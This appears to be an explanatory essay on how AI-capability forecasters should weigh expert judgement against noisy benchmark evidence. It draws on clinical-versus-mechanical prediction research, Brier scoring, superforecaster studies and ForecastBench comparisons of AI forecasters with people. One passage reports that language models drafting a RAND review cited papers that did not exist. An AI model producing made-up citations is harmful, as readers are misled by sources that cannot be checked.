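# How forecasters should weigh expert judgement against noisy evidence about AI capabilities

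## What counts as expert judgement, and what counts as evidence?

Governments, investors and AI companies plan using estimates of what AI systems can do now and what they will be able to do later. Forecasters base these estimates on expert judgement, meaning the opinions of people who know the field, and on evidence, meaning measurements, mostly from tests in which AI systems attempt tasks that people have also done. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the study of how to weigh opinion against data to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a comparison of three prison psychiatrists with a simple tally of favourable factors. The literature on AI forecasting is much newer, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,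 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that it still lacks forecasts that have come due and can be checked.

Suppose a forecaster must say, in late November 2026, how capable the best AI systems are and how capable they will be in a year. She has a benchmark table, a survey of researchers and a laboratory's own statement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Her table comes from METR, a nonprofit that reports its results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported fast gains that are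 also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks of about one work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach roughly ten work weeks in a year.

The AI researchers who answered the survey in 2023 gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The laboratory's statement is OpenAI's published record of how its models perform on research work inside the company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated that those models complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time. His estimate is higher than OpenAI's own because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. The forecaster has to reach one answer from a work week, about 16 minutes and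 the year 2047.

Expert judgement is an estimate that a knowledgeable person forms in their head, without a fixed rule for combining the inputs. A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure, such as a formula or a trend line, that always turns the same inputs into the same forecast. Both terms describe how a forecast is made, not how good it is. Grove and Meehl count a procedure as crude as a single cut-off on one variable as mechanical, because they require only that anyone who repeats the procedure gets the same result. An expert who studies twenty charts before naming a number is still exercising judgement if the last step happens in their head.

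### Collecting information and combining it

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished the kind of information a forecaster has from the way the forecaster combines it. Critics had complained that advocates of formulas just trusted test scores more than interviews. Grove and Meehl answer that this confuses the data with the way of combining them. A clinician can form an impression by reading test scores, and a clerk can code interview notes as numbers and enter them in an equation. A formula may even include a skilled clinician's rating of a patient as a term.

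*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the clearest illustration, a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to severity, and also rated its overall severity. Einhorn then developed formulas that used the pathologists' ratings to predict how long the patients lived, and validated them against actual survival. The formulas' predictions had a modest but statistically significant relation to survival, while the overall ratings had almost none.

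The pathologists had therefore seen something real in the slides, and no formula could have worked without their skill in reading them. Their mistake was in how they combined their own observations. Ægisdóttir (2006) notes more generally that the statistical method may still require advanced training in collecting the information, even if the arithmetic needs none.

Measurements of AI capabilities can also depend on expert judgement. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, to estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors to a public contest in training a language model quickly, and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in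 speed, or around $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The comparison then uses this figure as if it had been measured directly, although METR calls it very uncertain.

An expert's forecast can also rest partly on a rule, such as extending a trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the best measured 50% time horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because it was unclear to her whether the more recent pace was faster than that trend. About 20 of those hours came from the trend and the rest from her judgement. By contrast, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used only a rule. They combined many benchmarks into a capability index with one score per model, fitted a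 straight line to the best scores and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

"Experts or data" is thus two choices, and all four combinations occur:

| | Combined in the head | Combined by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs from people's judgement** | A manager hears several engineers' impressions of a new model and names a date | The median answer of a survey; remembered working hours in METR's cost comparison |
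| **Inputs from tests** | Cotra's 24 hours | The trend line that Ho and colleagues fitted |

The survey on the forecaster's desk belongs in the upper right cell because each answer is a judgement, but the median combines the answers mechanically. This may surprise people who classify surveys as "expert judgement".

The boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. Dawes and colleagues concede that it is not always clear where coding an observation stops and combining observations starts, since nearly every input to a formula already involves someone's judgement. People also choose the rules. Someone decides, for example, whether a trend line starts in 2019 or 2024, and that choice matters a great deal for time horizons.

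Grove and Meehl argue that people cannot follow both an equation and expert judgement when the two disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and refuse the applicant. A forecaster who states probabilities can settle on a number in between, but she still has to choose between a rule and her own judgement when deciding how far to move toward each side.

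### Now, the next score, and the world

The forecaster's sources disagree partly because they address different questions. Some describe what systems can do today, some forecast measured scores, and others forecast effects in the world.

Even the capabilities of current AI models are uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take humans about 12 hours with 50% success, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks were more often guesses than measurements, and the model solved so much of the test that little was left to set an upper limit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit comparable to a degree Celsius, so every available scale tracks something related to capability rather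 than capability itself. Ho and colleagues, who built one such index, write that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. They found that Claude models scored higher than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images.

Evidence about how well today's models do open-ended work may consist entirely of expert judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful.

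Forecasting a score is easier than forecasting "capability" in one way, because everyone can agree on what number to look up. Cotra's January forecast, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours, shows what can still go wrong. Within two months, Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, against about five for the model that led when she made the forecast, and she called her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR added far longer tasks to the test. Anyone who predicts a score has to predict how both the test and the models will change, because the year-end score may come from a different set of tasks than the one in use when the forecast was made.

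Effects in the world depend on capability, but also on whether firms buy the systems, reorganise around them and trust the output. Sarma and colleagues point out that respondents to the researchers' survey gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a reason to expect a gap even within one person's job. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work are tied to other tasks and other people, and colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether someone did them well.

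### What is wrong with the evidence

Sorting the sources by task solves some of the forecaster's problems, but the evidence still conflicts, part of it is false, and it arrives late.

Some conflicts come only from reading one test in two ways. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, the model's time horizon at 50% success was a record 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% success it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). A reader could see either record growth or a standstill in the same runs. A difference in success rates doesn't explain the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's internal record, because Naam compared them both at 80%. He used a capability index to estimate the newest models' horizons, and the benchmark-based figure was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's own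 work. His adjustment and the conversion from the index are both open to challenge, but only a very large error in them would close the gap.

Vivid evidence about AI capabilities can be false. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as users, drew wide attention as an apparent sign of what autonomous systems could do. Sarma and colleagues recount that security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that humans had largely directed. Their own review had a smaller problem of the same kind, because language models wrote most of the draft and RAND staff had to remove citations to papers that did not exist. Test scores can also mislead unintentionally, for instance when the questions have leaked into a model's training data.

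Outdated evidence is harder to notice, because it looks like current evidence. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic used an internal capability index to put recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR, which worked with the company's data from August to October 2026, estimated 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its estimate included models Anthropic had not yet released. The two figures are close, and both fall within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Still, an outsider working only from released models would have been estimating the pace of progress without data on the newest models.

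### Scoring a forecast

Testing whether judgement or a rule does better requires a way to grade forecasts. One standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen.

Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. If 60 of 200 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. Another forecaster answers 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 do. Her forecasts are just as well calibrated and far more useful.

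The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. In the example, the forecaster who always answers 30% scores 0.21 and her rival scores 0.09. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

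The squaring has a purpose. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't control the last term. The first is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes and does worse if she overstates her confidence.

These tools suit some AI forecasts much better than others. Nobody can grade a median of 2047 for many years, but a forecast of next year's benchmark score can be graded next year. Ranges can be graded as well as probabilities. Across many forecasts like Cotra's, about 60% of results should fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles, though a single result is weak evidence about the forecaster.

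Grading also assumes that somebody knows the outcome, which is only partly true when measurements are as noisy as METR's. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model's time horizon exceeds 24 hours. If the true value is 26 hours but the test returns 22, measurement error gives her a Brier score of 0.81 instead of the 0.01 she deserved.

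## When does trained judgement beat a rule applied to data?

Trained judgement rarely beats a rule in the comparisons that psychologists have scored. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas. Grove and Meehl report that the formula did as well or better in every study except one, which Meehl scored for the clinicians because its statistics were inflated. In a 1943 comparison, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades. They had personality and interest tests and an eight-page questionnaire, and they interviewed each student before classes began. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. It matched the counsellors for female students and beat them for male students.

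*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. Grove and Meehl, describing the same data, counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as the one between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By that standard, rules were more accurate in 64 studies, human judges were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64.

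Grove and Meehl think ties between judges and the rule should count for the rule because it usually costs less. That argument is good for a clinic with thousands of patients but weaker for someone who makes one important forecast a year. In most of the studies, though, the judges had all the rule's data and more, and still only tied or lost. Their experience and training made little difference. The eight studies that the judges won had no field or type of judge in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those wins to chance and the extra information.

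None of this evidence is about technology. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the review left out even weather and horse races. A formula for patients or students can also draw on hundreds of similar past cases, which AI forecasters seldom have. Whether the result carries over to AI depends on why the rules outperform judgement.

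### Why simple rules win

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinical psychologists who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each test gave 11 scores, and Goldberg could check the judgements against the recorded diagnoses of 861 patients. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that imitated how that person weighed the scores, without using the diagnoses. Yet Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that 26 of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than the formulas that imitated them.

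Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people are inconsistent. Someone who sees the same case twice often reaches different conclusions, while a formula gives the same answer both times.

Dawes wanted to know whether the judges' weights contributed to the formulas' accuracy. He and Bernard Corrigan tried formulas with equal weights and formulas with random weights. In the random ones, they fixed only the direction of each variable, so that better test scores, for example, always raised the predicted grade. The table shows Dawes's average correlations between forecasts and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. The last column shows the results for weights fitted to some past outcomes and tested on others.

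| What they forecast | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

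Random weights with the correct signs did about as well as the models of the judges in the first two rows and clearly better in the other two. So the judges' own weights were no better than arbitrary ones with the same signs. People contributed by choosing the variables and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concludes that experts are good at selecting and coding information and bad at combining it, which fits what Einhorn found among the pathologists.

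Equal weights do well because averaging cancels some of the error in each cue. If four cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their plain average correlates 4 × 0.3 / √(4 + 12 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47 with the outcome. The exact weights matter little. When X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80 with each other.

Fitting weights to past outcomes helps only when there are enough cases, and Dawes suggests at least 15 or 20 per variable. Fitted weights performed easily the best in the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients for 11 scores. In the study of grades, which had only 90 students for 10 variables, equal weights performed better. AI forecasters have few leading models to learn from and many possible explanations for those models' scores, which favors a simple rule over a complex one.

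Dawes knew of one published exception to Goldberg's result. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgements were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, whose distributions were very lopsided, and found that most of the models beat the officers they modelled. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

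### The lens model and the broken leg

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as someone who cannot see an outcome directly and has to look at it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. Later researchers turned this picture into an equation. Fit one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues, and a second that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. Then, in the data used for fitting,

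r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the person's accuracy, measured as the correlation between their judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well the cues predict the outcome, and Rₛ is how consistently the person follows their own formula. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when the person weighs the cues sensibly. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the person tends to depart from their formula in the same direction as the outcome departs from its own. In words, accuracy is sensible weighting times predictability times consistency, plus whatever the person picks up that the formulas miss.

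Suppose the cues predict the outcome with a correlation of 0.6 (Rₑ), and a person weights them well (G = 0.9) but inconsistently (Rₛ = 0.7), with no insight beyond the cues (C = 0). The person's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38. A formula copied from that person is perfectly consistent, so it scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. To match it, the person would need real insight beyond the cues, with a C of about 0.28. Kahneman and Klein cite a 2008 meta-analysis of lens-model studies, by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, which found that such formulas generally beat the judges they copy, in large part because the judges are inconsistent.

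Meehl generally favoured formulas over judgement, and his best-known exception belongs in the C term. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are rare, and anyone who knows about this one should ignore the formula. Similarly, a trend line through METR's time horizons had no term for the far longer tasks that METR added to its test in November. A forecaster who heard of the change in advance had a good reason to depart from the line.

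In a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a formula see too many exceptions to it, and make more wrong corrections than right ones. If a rule is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, overrides chosen at random will be right only 20% of the time. Overriding improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases a person chooses to override.

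Selective memory can make expert judgement look better against a formula than it is. Dawes points out that people remember the exceptional student who succeeded despite a modest test score and forget the many whose results the formula predicted correctly. Some hunches are also self-fulfilling. A waiter who expects a poor tip may serve the table carelessly and so get one. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who made fewer. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their predictions before the outcomes are known, so that failures are as easy to find as successes. Forecasters can do the same whenever their judgement departs from a trend line.

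### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein started with opposite views of expert judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out, but the training school's figures showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews and was impressed by them. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed.

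Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain stable cues to what will happen, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for either condition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

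Trained judgement worked well for the fire commanders Klein studied because burning buildings give real warning signs and commanders soon find out whether they read them correctly. Under pressure, the commanders usually came up with only one plan, not the two that Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare. They recognised the kind of fire from more than a decade of experience, imagined how the obvious plan would play out, and changed it if they saw a flaw. They moved on to another plan only if they couldn't fix the first. Nurses in neonatal intensive care likewise spotted dangerous infections before blood tests did. Some of the signs they used had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

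These studies don't show that commanders or nurses would beat a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their colleagues' opinion of them, and Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that an experienced clinician can outperform novices and still do worse than a linear model. The better argument for relying on the commander's judgement is that there may be no formula to use instead. Building one requires a known list of relevant variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. The case for judgement is strongest where experts can learn the cues but nobody can yet build a formula.

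Rules do better than judgement when cues are weak, because people struggle to detect weak patterns and to apply them consistently. Rules also do better when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, because a person's attention occasionally lapses. Airport trains run automatically for this reason.

Even a real expert's skill can be narrow. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors who are good with hard figures may be much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. Skill at building AI models is therefore not by itself evidence of skill at forecasting what those models will be able to do.

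### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a group that fails both conditions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored the long-range forecasts of 284 experts on political and economic events. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock also found that simple extrapolations did better than the experts. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

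That was too pessimistic about shorter forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, most of which would be settled within a year, and the organisers graded the forecasts with Brier scores. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so it could test what made forecasters more accurate.

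Training took under an hour and covered habits such as starting from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Welton Chang and colleagues found in a 2016 analysis that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the year. Putting people in teams helped more. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Each year the project also put roughly the top 2% of forecasters in teams together. As a group, these superforecasters did not fall back to the average the next year, which they would have done if their scores had been luck. It is harder to tell how much of their later advantage came from their own skill and how much from having unusually good teammates.

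Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) studied the sources of these gains by dividing a forecaster's error into bias, noise and lack of information. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Noise is variation in someone's forecasts that is unrelated to what happens, while information is variation that tracks what happens. They estimated that about half of the improvement came from less noise, with the rest split between less bias and more information. The estimates depend on a statistical model, since nobody can observe noise in a single forecast. Still, they fit Goldberg's finding well. Much of the benefit of training, teamwork and selection came from giving forecasters some of a formula's consistency, or from finding people who already had it.

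The tournament also gave its forecasters many precise questions with prompt answers, which Tetlock's earlier experts had lacked. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still follows this model. It considers people for superforecaster status only after at least 100 questions, according to Hatch in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026).

### Which AI forecasts get feedback

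An engineer who predicts whether a model will complete a familiar programming task is in a position somewhat like the fire commander's. She sees the result within minutes or hours, usually knows whether the code works, and may make thousands of these predictions. Her intuition about that model on that sort of task deserves a good deal of weight. It deserves less when a new model arrives, because some of the cues she learned will have changed, and even less for tasks whose results she can't easily check.

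A researcher who predicts next year's benchmark scores gets clear feedback, but slowly. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so ten misses in one year may teach the researcher only as much as one. Even a hundred forecasts over ten years may therefore provide little practice. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, reports that some specialists similarly think the run of forecasts that underestimated AI in recent years should count as one big correlated failure. A trend line is more consistent than the researcher, whose best chance of beating it is to know a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a change in the test.

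Nobody who predicts when general AI will arrive has had feedback on that question, because there are no past cases, and people may not agree on whether it has happened. A long career in the field doesn't fix this. A rule has the same problem, since it also needs a measurable outcome and similar past cases. Anyone who extends a trend line to general AI has to choose the score at which general AI begins. Meehl's and Grove's results give no reason to prefer such a line to an expert's guess.

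### AI systems against superforecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they are hard to classify as either judgement or a rule, the two methods Meehl compared. The leading system on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, comes from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final number. Its steps are fixed in advance, like a rule's, but each involves something like judgement.

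The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

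"Indistinguishable" here means only that the institute's test did not detect a difference, and a test with few questions can easily miss one. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were about 0.15. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

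Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its description of the baseline is accurate, and the institute lists the age of the data among its own caveats. Still, the baseline is a little stronger than "working alone" suggests, because taking the median of many people's forecasts removes much of the individual noise.

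Hatch adds that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on the institute's adjustment for difficulty. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, tested the adjustment on the market questions (*The Copier Line*, 2026) and found that the superforecasters' mix of questions had lowered their score by far too little to matter. The different questions therefore probably do not explain why the scores are so close. The check does not cover the other half of the benchmark, and it cannot show how superforecasters would do with today's questions and information.

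Good Judgment's most serious objection is that a system could get a respectable score on ForecastBench by repeating what market traders already believe. The benchmark shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price every time would score 70.9, on a scale where higher is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have improved their scores. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

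The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and they scored 75.6 against Cassi's 76.6. Both appear to have added something to the market's forecast, but the evidence is thin. The superforecasters' result rests on 57 settled questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. After Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested, no entry was demonstrably ahead of the market. The objection that entries copied the market is strong for most of the leaderboard but weaker for the system at the centre of the dispute.

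Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut came, but forecasting 100% instead of, say, 92% improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.0064, and a forecast of 100% would have scored very badly if it had been wrong.

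A contest in which everyone answers the same questions at the same time would be far more informative, and Hatch has invited AI companies to join one. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, but it is still unsettled how well they do on long-range questions and on AI progress. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones.

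## How well do people handle reports that conflict, are partly false or arrive late?

Clausewitz, who served as a Prussian officer in the Napoleonic Wars, wrote in *On War* that many reports in war contradict each other, even more are false, and most are doubtful. Textbooks told commanders to trust only information that is certain, but he thought this advice was useless because there is so little of it. He argued that officers instead need the judgement to tell good reports from bad, which comes from knowing people and war, and that they have to go by probabilities.

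Clausewitz also made two specific claims. The first is that a commander is lucky when reports contradict each other, because he then checks them. He is much worse off when each new report confirms and enlarges the last, until he acts on a picture that is entirely false. The second is that a commander should hold on to his first conviction. People believe bad news more readily than good, so a commander who isn't hopeful by nature should deliberately lean towards hope. Clausewitz based these claims on experience rather than data, but psychologists and economists have since tested versions of both.

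In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several computers' messages, some of which partly repeated one computer's figure. The instructions explained this, and participants could have removed the repetition with simple arithmetic, but many still counted the repeated figure several times. This seems to support Clausewitz's view that agreement between reports can mislead.

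### More material, more confidence

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published a test of whether more information improves judgement. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates read about a real man, "Joseph Kidd", in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes and said how confident they were. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

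| After reading about | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| His basic circumstances | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| His childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| High school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

Participants' accuracy hardly changed, while their confidence rose by about 20 points. The clinicians were no more accurate than the students. Participants also changed fewer answers with each instalment, about 13 after the second and 8 after the fourth, as if they were mostly fitting new material into a view they had already formed.

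This was only one case, and the file may have held little relevant to the questions. That would explain why accuracy stayed flat, but not why confidence rose. Paul Slovic found much the same in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers. As he raised the number of facts about each horse from 5 to 40, they became more confident but no better at picking winners.

### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

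Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky hypothesized in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that people misplace their confidence because they respond mostly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and less to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the writer's credibility is weight.

They tested this with coins. Participants learned that a spun coin landed on one side 60% of the time, and had to judge from a set of results whether it favoured heads or tails. If both are equally likely beforehand, the odds that it favours heads are

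(0.6 / 0.4)^(heads − tails) = 1.5^(heads − tails).

The odds depend only on how many more heads than tails came up. That lead is five for both five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins, so both give odds of 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The participants' median confidence was 92.5% for the small, one-sided sample, which is slightly too high, and 60% for the larger, more even one, which is far too low.

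This helped settle an old disagreement. The psychologist Ward Edwards had found that people revise their beliefs too little, while Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that researchers conclude too much from small experiments. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) points out that Edwards showed people large samples of moderate strength, whereas the researchers saw fairly strong effects in small samples. The same neglect of weight would produce both results.

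Knowing a subject may make the problem worse. Tversky also describes an experiment with 23 psychology students who considered themselves knowledgeable about politics but not football, or the reverse. They predicted football games and state results in the 1988 presidential election, and were more overconfident in their strong subject. They then ranked bets on their own predictions against lotteries with the same stated chance of winning, and preferred to bet on their strong subject. Those bets would have won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for their weak subject and 69% for the lotteries. The experiment is weak evidence about professionals, since the participants were students who rated their own knowledge, but it is a good reason not to treat an expert's eagerness to bet as evidence that the expert is right.

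METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a striking figure based on very few long tasks, was high in strength and low in weight.

### Deciding whether something has changed

Forecasters often have to decide whether a surprising result is noise or the start of something new. In 2025, for example, they had to judge whether AI progress had sped up. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied this problem with a game that has a correct answer. A computer draws balls from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls without telling the participant. After each draw, the participant states the probability that the switch has happened.

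The right answer depends on two things besides the balls. One is d, the ratio that measures how different the bins are. If the bins are 60% and 40% red, d is 1.5, and if they are 90% and 10% red, d is 9. The other is q, the chance of a switch before each draw. If the odds of a switch were o before a blue ball, they become

d × (o + q) / (1 − q).

If the bins are similar (d = 1.5) and switches are rare (q = 5%), two blue balls in a row mean only a 17% chance of a switch, and it takes five in a row for the chance to pass 50%. If the bins are very different (d = 9) and switches are common (q = 20%), a single blue ball raises the chance to 69% and a second raises it to about 96%. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore need more blue balls to conclude that a switch had happened in the first setting than in the second.

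In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each played 18 rounds of ten draws, with d and q on the screen throughout. In the most precise and unstable setting, a blue ball should typically have raised their probability by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by about 12. In the noisiest and most stable setting, they raised it by 2 points when the correct increase was about 6. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 settings, by the largest margin where the signals were clearest and change was most common. Massey and Wu call this pattern "system neglect", because people focus on the signal and too little on the system that produced it. System neglect predicts in which settings people will overreact or underreact relative to other settings, but not whether they overreact overall.

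Overreaction was much easier to see in a different task. Fifty students only had to predict the colour of the next ball, so they should have switched to blue once a change was more likely than not. On average, they waited until the true probability of a change was 90% in the most precise and unstable setting, but switched at 11% in the noisiest and most stable one. They got 64% of their predictions right, while someone using the formula would have got 69%.

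Massey and Wu found the same pattern in another experiment, with 32 students, which they ran to check whether random error could have produced it. When the right answer is close to 100%, for instance, nearly all mistakes will be too low. They therefore chose sequences whose correct final answers were all between roughly 40% and 60%.

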